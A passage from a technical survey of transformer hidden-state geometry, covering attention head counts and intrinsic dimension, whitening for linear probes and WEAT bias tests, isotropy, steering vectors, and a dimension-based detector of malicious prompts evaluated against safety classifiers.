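For $T = 1000$, $D = 4$ and three heads of size 2, $q$ is about 23, so reducing the error tenfold takes at least $10^{23}$ times as many parameters. With heads of size 64, $q$ is only 0.24, and the same reduction may take less than twice as many. The theorem therefore implies rapid parameter growth for small heads on long inputs, but requires little growth at the head sizes of real language models. A single head large enough to store the whole input also avoids this rapid growth.

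The proof covers one layer without layer normalisation. In experiments with one-layer models, the target was the sum of four maxima over up to 128 random vectors. The error grew with the length of the input when the model had fewer than four heads, but fell to about a millionth of the target's variance with four. The results were similar when the total width stayed at about 32, which suggests that the number of heads matters here, not just the extra parameters.

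The tests on real data are less convincing. A two-layer model had to pick the right passage for a question from up to 64 candidates, and its training accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew unless it had at least about 12 heads. A four-layer image model had a similar transition at about 10 heads. Yu, Bao and colleagues take these numbers as the intrinsic dimensions of the tasks, but nobody measured those dimensions independently, so the results can't confirm that the transition occurs where the theory predicts. They also conjecture that the number of heads times the number of layers matters in deeper models, rather than the number of heads alone. If so, the transitions would indicate dimensions of 24 and 40 rather than 12 and 10.

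### Two layers

Much the same group extended the argument to two layers the following year. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, used a target that compares pairs of tokens:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \max_{s,t}\; x_s^{\top}A_i\,x_t$$

In the first layer, one head can find the best partner $t$ for every token $s$ under one matrix $A_i$. In the second, one head can pick the best of these pairs. With $D$ heads in each layer, the error was about $10^{-5}$ of the target's variance for every $D$ from 2 to 6. When either layer had only $D-1$ heads, the error was $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ of the variance.

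The minimum number of heads in the first layer comes from counting comparisons. The target requires about $DT^2$ comparisons, and each first-layer head supplies about $T^2$. This count is part of a simplified model of how information moves between tokens, not a direct proof about transformers. It gives no minimum for the second layer, where the only evidence for one is the experiment.

More heads do not help with every task. *InfoFlow* also includes a target that compares three tokens at once, on which models with two heads per layer and models with four did almost equally badly, with errors above 85 per cent of the variance at just 16 tokens. A second layer can matter more than extra heads. On one task that looks for the best pair of tokens, two layers with one head each reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a parameter count that grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon$, whereas a single layer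 needs a parameter count that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that increases with the length of the input.

### Setting the number from a dimension estimate

In *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) tried a rule that connects the number of heads to the dimension of hidden states. They trained an autoencoder with 64 internal variables on 60,000 hidden states from the last layer of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. During training they randomly switched off the later variables, so that the most useful information collected in the earlier ones. They then counted the variables before the point where the variance levelled off and got 9.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.6 to 9.8.

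One study compared 10 heads with 32 in a four-layer transformer of width 128, trained from scratch with ten random seeds. Every head had size 16, so the 10-head model had 69 per cent fewer attention parameters. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 82.13 per cent with 10 heads and 81.95 per cent with 32. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, it was 70.47 per cent with 10 heads and 70.37 per cent with 32. On both tasks, the accuracies were statistically equivalent to within one percentage point. A model trained with 32 heads, cut to the 10 most useful and then trained further reached 81.50 per cent on SST-2, slightly less than the model that started with 10.

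The MRPC result is weak evidence, because a model that always gives the more common answer scores 68.4 per cent. The SST-2 result shows that 10 heads are enough for this model, but not that the dimension estimate identified the right number. The standard design for a width of 128 and heads of size 16 would have 8 heads, so the 32-head model is the unusual one, with four times as many.

Boya and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps in their work. They have no theory linking the two numbers, tested only two head counts and used only one method to estimate dimension. The value of 10 came from a faulty version of the method, and the later, corrected estimate is 9.2. The estimate also ranges from 34 to about 5 depending on how strongly the autoencoder penalises the use of its variables, although they chose that setting by a fixed rule. Using a different measure would lead to different advice,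 since nearest-neighbour estimates for several open language models peak at about 20 and effective ranks are in the hundreds or thousands.

### More heads and fewer layers

Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey (2025), in *Leaner Transformers*, argue that extra heads make training easier. They collect the outputs of all heads for one input in a matrix with a row for each of $N$ tokens and $Hk$ columns, and consider its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A high condition number tends to slow down gradient descent. If all entries were independent and normally distributed, it would be roughly

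$$\frac{\sqrt{Hk}+\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{Hk}-\sqrt{N}}$$

as long as $Hk$ is well above $N$. For 200 tokens, 12 heads of size 64 would give about 3.1 and 24 such heads about 2.1. But 12 heads of size 128 would also give 2.1. The formula depends only on the total $Hk$, so it predicts no benefit from splitting a fixed width into more heads. Saratchandran and colleagues acknowledge that larger heads would work equally well in theory, and prefer more heads because they run in parallel.

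Real head outputs are not independent, since all heads average the same hidden states. The condition number nevertheless fell markedly when they retrained ViT-B, an image transformer, with more heads. They then traded layers for heads:

| Model | Original | Changed version | Result, original and changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, images | 12 layers, 12 heads, 86.6M parameters | 7 layers, 16 heads, 40.1M | accuracy 80.1% and 80.4% |
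| Crammed BERT | 16 layers, 12 heads, 119M | 10 layers, 24 heads, 84M | average score 78.6 and 78.6 |
| GPT-2 on simple stories | 12 layers, 12 heads, 89M | 4 layers, 16 heads, 64M | loss 2.47 and 2.41 |

The changed models are clearly more efficient, but conditioning may not be the reason. The smaller ViT-B also has MLP blocks of half the width, and some of the original models may have had too many layers. According to the text, an 8-layer ViT-B is more accurate than the original when it has more than 12 heads, but a caption also includes the version with exactly 12. If the caption is right, removing four layers improved the model without any extra heads. Saratchandran and colleagues offer no theory of the trade-off and tested models only up to about 200 million parameters.

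The condition number is also a poor substitute for a dimension count, because it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. It is 10 for the earlier cloud, which has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along 99 others. If the standard deviation along one of those 99 directions fell to 0.001, the condition number would rise to 10,000, while the effective rank would fall by only about one.

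### What head count could do to rank

More heads could spread hidden states over more dimensions. Suppose the hidden states entering a layer lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace. A single head averages them and multiplies the average by one matrix, so its output also has at most $r$ dimensions, and adding it to the residual stream gives at most $2r$. With $H$ heads, each computes its own average and applies its own matrix, so the limit is $(H+1)r$ or the model's width, whichever is smaller. For $r = 10$ and a large enough width, the limit is 20 dimensions with one head and 130 with twelve. If all twelve heads used the same attention weights, it would still be 20.

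In *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for singular values that shrink gradually. They also tested it by giving an input with rapidly shrinking singular values to one attention layer with random weights. The output's numerical rank, which is the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest, rose as they split the fixed width into more heads.

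This is the closest evidence on the question, but it comes from an untrained layer. The researchers note that the effect is hard to confirm in trained models. They instead measured the query matrices in trained versions of Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, with a width of 1,024 and different numbers of heads. The rank of the full query matrix rose with the number of heads, while the rank of each head's own part stayed roughly constant. The heads had therefore learned to read from different subspaces, but this is little evidence about where they write. Time series are also a special case, because their embeddings start out with very few dimensions. The limit of $(H+1)r$ does not constrain hidden states that already use most of the width, as those in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B do when measured by effective rank.

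Specialisation could instead mean that extra heads add fewer new dimensions than their number suggests. Cirrincione conjectures that directional heads, in which one token can attend strongly to another without the reverse, tend to write into aligned subspaces. Cirrincione shows that, for typical weights, a head's own output subspace is just as large whether or not the head is directional, so any loss of rank has to come from overlap between heads. However, another passage in the same paper contradicts this by limiting a directional head to two dimensions. The proposed test of the conjecture is to correlate how directional the heads are with the angles between their output subspaces, but Cirrincione reports no such measurement.

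A direct test would be to train language models that differ only in how many heads the same total width is divided into, with several random seeds each, and compare their hidden states layer by layer. In a second series with heads of fixed size, the models with fewer heads would need larger MLP blocks to keep the number of parameters equal. Both comparisons should exclude the first token's hidden state, which has a very large norm that might change with the number of heads.

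## Linear probes and similarity scores before and after whitening

Researchers can change the coordinates of a trained model's hidden states before reading them. Whitening does this by subtracting the mean and giving every direction equal variance. It can completely reorder cosine similarities. Its effect on a linear probe depends on how researchers train the probe.

### How a weight penalty favours dominant directions

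As with the rank-limited probes on Pythia and Mamba, whitening does not affect the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. In practice, however, researchers often add a penalty on the squared length of the weights, to keep the probe from fitting noise. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the training objective in whitened coordinates:

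$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\,v\cdot z_i}\right) + \tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $z_i$ is the whitened hidden state of example $i$, $y_i$ is its label (1 or −1), $v$ holds the weights on the whitened coordinates, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda_j$ is the original variance along principal component $j$. A feature with variance 100 needs a tenth of the weight of one with variance 1 to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty is a hundredth as large.

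For example, suppose two coordinates carry the same signal $u$ with independent noise of equal relative strength, but on different scales: $x_1 = 10(u+e_1)$ and $x_2 = u+e_2$. Without a penalty on its weights, the best probe gives both coordinates equal influence, which halves the noise variance compared with using either one alone. With a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to each coordinate's covariance with the label, so the first weight is 10 times the second. The first coordinate then supplies 99 per cent of the score, and the second does almost nothing to reduce the noise.

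Leaving out the penalty does not always remove this bias. If a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the weights grow. Gradient descent then turns the weights towards the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This preference for short weight vectors again favours high-variance directions. Hidden states are often separable, since a hyperplane can almost always split 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

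Stopping training early has a similar effect. With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. If the variances are 100 and 1 and the step size is 0.01, the error along the dominant direction vanishes in one step, while the error along the other takes about 230 steps to fall by 90 per cent. This is probably part of why Kim and colleagues' probes on a Qwen model needed standardised coordinates and longer training.

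### Shortcuts in images and text

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three datasets in which an irrelevant cue usually goes with the right answer. The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are much more common in contradictions.

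They fine-tuned an image network, ResNet-50, on each image dataset and BERT on MultiNLI. They then trained penalised linear probes on raw, standardised and whitened versions of the final-layer vectors. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue. A probe that recognises water instead of birds does badly on water birds pictured against land, even if its overall accuracy is high.

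On Waterbirds, the probe's worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher with whitened vectors than with raw ones and 23.6 points higher than with standardised ones, so standardising made the probe about 10 points worse. Standardising equalises the coordinates' variances but leaves them correlated, so dominant directions can remain. Whitening also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The results were similar with newer image and text models, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

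After whitening, the probes relied on directions with much lower variance in all three datasets, but this made no clear difference on MultiNLI. Whitening can help only if the shortcut has higher variance than the real evidence. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not produce such a high-variance feature, and that a model may need these words to recognise contradictions.

The experiment is weak support for whitening language model states before probing, because the only text dataset showed no significant gain. The vectors also came from networks fine-tuned on the biased data, and this fine-tuning may have increased the variance of the shortcut. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about probes trained on raw vectors. Ordinary validation accuracy would not have exposed their reliance on shortcuts, since the validation data contained them too.

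### Whitening with too few samples

Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples, each with one reliable coordinate, one misleading coordinate and many noise coordinates. The misleading coordinate was five times as large as the reliable one and agreed with the label in 90 per cent of examples. A probe trained on the raw data classified most examples by the misleading coordinate and used the noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions. Their theorem implies that if the data are whitened and there are more noise coordinates than examples, the reliable coordinate has about 46 times as much influence on the probe's score as the misleading one.

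However, whitening with the sample's own covariance matrix worked poorly when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples. Chance makes the measured variance along some directions far too small, and whitening then stretches those directions. If a cloud has a true variance of 1 in each of $d$ directions, the smallest variance measured in a sample of $n$ points is roughly

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

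If every direction has a true variance of 1, the smallest variance estimated from 1,000 points in 768 dimensions is about 0.015. Whitening therefore stretches that direction about eightfold, when it should not stretch it at all. The factor falls to 1.4 with 10,000 points and 1.1 with 100,000. Researchers can reduce the problem by correcting the estimated variances before whitening, a method called shrinkage. On the three real datasets, shrinkage made no significant difference.

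Whitening fails in another way when the sample has fewer points than dimensions. An identity in the proof by Holstege and colleagues shows that all the whitened points then have the same length and the same dot product with one another. If a researcher whitens 500 linearly independent hidden states of width 768 with their own covariance matrix, every pair has a cosine of −1/499, whatever the tokens are. The covariance matrix therefore has to come from a larger, separate sample.

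### Word-association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test measures social bias in word vectors. It takes two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family terms. The association of a target word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations over all target words. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles the target words between the sets.

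*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports ten standard tests on seven models before and after whitening. For the transformers, they averaged each word's final-layer vector over up to 20 sentences and estimated the covariance matrix from up to 100,000 other sentences. The table shows how many of the ten results gained or lost statistical significance, along with rank correlations with human ratings of word similarity (WordSim-353) and sentence similarity (STS-B). The two SimCSE models received extra training that spreads out their vectors.

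| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Results that changed | Word similarity, before and after | Sentence similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 of 10 | 0.26, 0.62 | 0.43, 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 of 10 | 0.45, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 of 10 | 0.56, 0.66 | 0.63, 0.58 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 of 10 | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.81 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 of 10 | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.79 |
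| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 of 10 | 0.48, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.60 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 of 10 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.68 |

The mean cosine is a poor guide to how many results change, because the effect size is unaffected by shifting or rescaling all the cosines together. Adding the same amount to every cosine cancels in $s(w)$, and multiplying them all by the same factor cancels when the difference is divided by the standard deviation. Uniform compression changes neither the effect size nor the p-value, although Ono and colleagues suggest that strong anisotropy compresses the range of cosines until real associations lose significance. A direction shared by all the words cannot distort the test by itself, but unequal variance can, because differences along a dominant direction then outweigh all the others.

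Whitening reversed some results in GPT-2. The effect size for associating musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05. Hardly anyone would dispute that association, so its recovery is good evidence that the raw scores were wrong. The large improvement in word similarity also supports this conclusion.

Whitening did not always help, though. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, the same association fell from 1.47 to 0.15, and both SimCSE models became worse at sentence similarity. Their extra training had already arranged the vectors so that cosines match meaning, and whitening may have disturbed this. Whitening brings the mean cosine near zero by construction, so a value near zero does not show that the new scores are better.

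Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were racial associations, tested by comparing European-American and African-American names. Ono and colleagues do not determine the cause. Word frequency is one possible cause, because Puccetti and colleagues found that it correlates with BERT's outlier coordinates. If one set of names is rarer in the training text, the raw test may partly compare common names with rare ones. Researchers could check this by matching the names for frequency.

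### Whether hidden states should be even

Whitening after training leaves the model unchanged. Several researchers have instead tried to spread a model's vectors more evenly across directions during training, with conflicting results.

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* reports tests of three such methods during fine-tuning. One penalises high cosines between output vectors, as Gao and colleagues had done. Another forces the singular values of the output matrix to decline slowly, and the third trains a reversible network to map hidden states to a normal distribution. Only two of about 100 comparisons on the GLUE language tests with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT showed a significant improvement, roughly what chance would produce.

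Controlling the singular values increased evenness the most but also reduced performance the most. In a translation model, it raised a measure of the output matrix's evenness from about 0.88 to its maximum of 1. The English–Romanian translation score fell from 26.2 to 22.9 BLEU, and the German–English score fell from 22.8 to 16.3.

These results are good evidence against using the methods to improve a trained model, but weaker evidence about whether evenness itself helps. The cosine penalty did not change the measured evenness of the translation model, so we can't tell from that experiment whether more evenness would have helped. The singular-value method sometimes stopped a model from learning a task at all, but the damage may have come from forcibly changing a trained matrix rather than from evenness.

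Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) found that less even representations can perform better. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* cites their work as evidence of a benefit across many tasks, and explains the benefit by arguing that evenness conflicts with the tight clusters that suit a classifier. Its experiments adjusted word and sentence vectors directly to suit a linear classifier on four tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and tagging parts of speech. As the clusters became tighter, IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

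An even cloud can contain clusters, contrary to the paper's proof. For example, four tight clusters at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have equal variance along both axes and no correlation, so their IsoScore is 1. The proof wrongly equates evenness with large distances between all points, but enlarging a cloud increases those distances without changing its IsoScore. Evenness and clustering do conflict when there are few clusters and many dimensions, as with two clusters far apart.

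Whitening gives a cloud of points equal variance in every direction without changing the accuracy of the best linear probe, so evenness doesn't prevent linear classification. But whitening can make clusters hard to detect from distances and cosines. Suppose two classes of equal size sit at +1 and −1 along one of 768 whitened directions and vary at random along the rest. The average squared distance is 1,534 between two points of the same class and 1,538 between points of different classes. A linear probe could separate these classes without error, but a nearest-neighbour search would hardly distinguish them.

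This helps explain the conflicting results. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* points out that evenness has mostly helped in tasks that rank items by similarity, such as search or matching sentences across languages. Clusters can hurt performance on these tasks, for instance if a model groups sentences by language instead of meaning. Whether evenness helps therefore depends on how a researcher or a later layer uses the vectors.

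### Directions that change the prediction

Neither a successful probe nor a high variance shows that the model uses a direction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, measured use more directly, by calculating how small changes to the hidden states affect the predicted next word. Let $p$ be the predicted probabilities and $J$ the matrix that describes how the scores before the softmax respond to a small change $\delta$ in the hidden states. The change in the prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), is then roughly

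$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}K\delta, \qquad K = J^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)J$$

The leading eigenvectors of $K$ are the directions in which a small change affects the prediction most. For example, suppose the final layer chooses between two words, and the hidden state's position along one direction equals the difference between their scores. If the model considers both words equally likely, a step of 0.1 along that direction changes the prediction by about 0.00125. If it gives one word a probability of 99 per cent, the same step has about a 25th of the effect. Steps along all other directions don't change the prediction, even if the hidden states vary greatly there.

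Mudarisov and colleagues tested ten open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They shifted the hidden states by equal distances, either along the leading eigenvectors of $K$ or at right angles to them. Shifts along the leading eigenvectors had effects orders of magnitude larger in almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The participation ratio of $K$ increased with depth but stayed far below the model's width.

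A gap of this sign is expected, because the eigenvectors of $K$ are by definition the directions with the largest effect. The new findings are the size of the gap and that the approximation holds for real changes. Many directions must also have no first-order effect, because $K$ covers the hidden states of all tokens up to the predicted position, about 2 million numbers for a 500-token text in Llama 2 7B, but its rank is below 32,000, the size of the vocabulary. The test covers one prediction at a time, so a direction with no effect on the next word may still affect a later one.

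$K$ is calculated without using the variance of the hidden states, so its results can differ from those of principal component analysis. GPT-2's final layer is a likely example, since a few coordinates there dominate the cosine but setting them to zero barely changes the predictions. The results can also differ from a probe's, because a probe may find information that later layers don't use. Whitening can't resolve either difference, because it uses only the variance.

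### Steering vectors that work in the wrong direction

Steering is another way to test whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies a common method in which the vector is the average difference between hidden states for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Any mean shared by all hidden states cancels out in the subtraction, so a high average cosine similarity does not directly distort the steering vector.

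Braun tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality, computing each vector from 250 pairs of answers and evaluating it on 500 questions. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. Because an average can hide many such failures, studies of steering should also report the share of examples where steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

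Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the two kinds of answers overlapped less along the steering vector. This makes sense because the method adds the same vector every time, and if the differences point in many directions, their average fits few of them well.

However, close agreement between the differences does not guarantee good steering. When Braun used prompts with explicit instructions or examples of the behaviour, the differences agreed much more closely, and with some of these prompts, 10 pairs produced almost the same vector as the full dataset. Yet these vectors steered no better on average than the others. A very stable vector can still fail to capture what the model uses to choose an answer.

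For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two kinds of hidden states overlapped along the steering vector, but linear discriminant analysis separated them completely. Like the steering vector, this method starts from the difference between the two averages, but it first whitens by the variation within each class. Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 vectors that determined the direction, and so few points in 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable. The result therefore doesn't show that the model encodes these behaviours clearly in a direction that the steering vector misses. Testing on held-out examples would show whether the behaviours are decodable.

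### Dimension profiles as a detector of malicious prompts

Some probes use a summary of the hidden states instead of the states themselves. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used the nearest-neighbour estimator Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt, at each layer of Llama 3 8B. They then trained a linear classifier on these few dozen numbers to recognise malicious prompts before the model answers.

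They used three collections of prompts, each with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless examples of 500 to 1,000 tokens. For comparison, they ran two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. They also trained a classifier on the entropy (uncertainty) of the next-word predictions decoded from each layer.

| Collection | Dimension profile | Entropy profile | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
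|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The comparison with the safety classifiers is unfair because Viswanathan and colleagues trained their own classifiers on examples from the same collections as the test prompts, but used the safety classifiers as they were. In the Attack collection, the harmless examples came from the Pile, a general training corpus, so a classifier could succeed by distinguishing documents from instructions. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples would be a better baseline.

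Prompt length is another possible shortcut. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension tend to rise with the number of points, so longer prompts can appear to have a higher dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by cutting every prompt to 1,024 tokens, but their detection data varied in length by up to a factor of two. If malicious and harmless prompts typically differ in length, their profiles could differ for that reason.

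Shorter prompts were harder to classify. At 100 to 200 tokens, the dimension profile's accuracy was 79 per cent on Malicious, 60 per cent on Jailbreak and 89 per cent on Attack. At 400 to 500 tokens, its accuracy on Jailbreak was still only 68 per cent, while the entropy profile reached 98 per cent. On longer prompts, the dimension profile was more accurate than the entropy profile. This sudden reversal suggests that the long and short prompts in this collection differ in more than length.

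The profile may largely reflect how predictable a text is. Across 2,244 ordinary texts, those with a higher dimension were harder for the model to predict, and shuffling a text's tokens raised its dimension. The shuffling result differs from Cheng and colleagues' because they compared the last tokens of many texts instead of all the tokens in one. Malicious prompts with unusual wording could stand out for the same reason, but so could harmless prompts with code or rare names.

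Even at 94 per cent accuracy, the detector would need a second check. If one prompt in 1,000 were malicious and the detector were equally accurate on malicious and benign prompts, it would raise about 64 false alarms for every correct one.

### Practical checks

Researchers who use a penalised probe should train it on both raw and whitened hidden states, and tune the penalty separately for each. If the results differ, they should look at examples where a suspected shortcut would give the wrong label. They should also retrain the probe with shuffled labels. If it still fits the training data perfectly, then a perfect fit to the real labels is no evidence that the hidden states encode the property.

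The sample used to estimate the covariance matrix should contain many times more vectors than the model's width, and they should be the same kind of vectors as those under study. Ono and colleagues estimated whitening from sentences and applied it to single words, whose vectors may not vary along the same directions. Extreme first tokens are best left out of the sample, because including them makes whitening shrink their direction so much that differences between ordinary tokens along it nearly disappear.

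Neither raw nor whitened vectors reliably give better similarity scores across models. Researchers should therefore choose between them by testing both against known answers, such as human ratings, on the same model and the same kind of text. If the two lead to opposite conclusions about a bias, they should report both.

To claim that a model uses a direction, researchers need to change the hidden states along it and compare the effect with that of changes along random directions. Changes of equal length show how sensitive the model is to each direction, but they may be far larger or smaller than the variation along it in real text. Researchers should therefore also compare changes scaled to the standard deviation of the hidden states along each direction.
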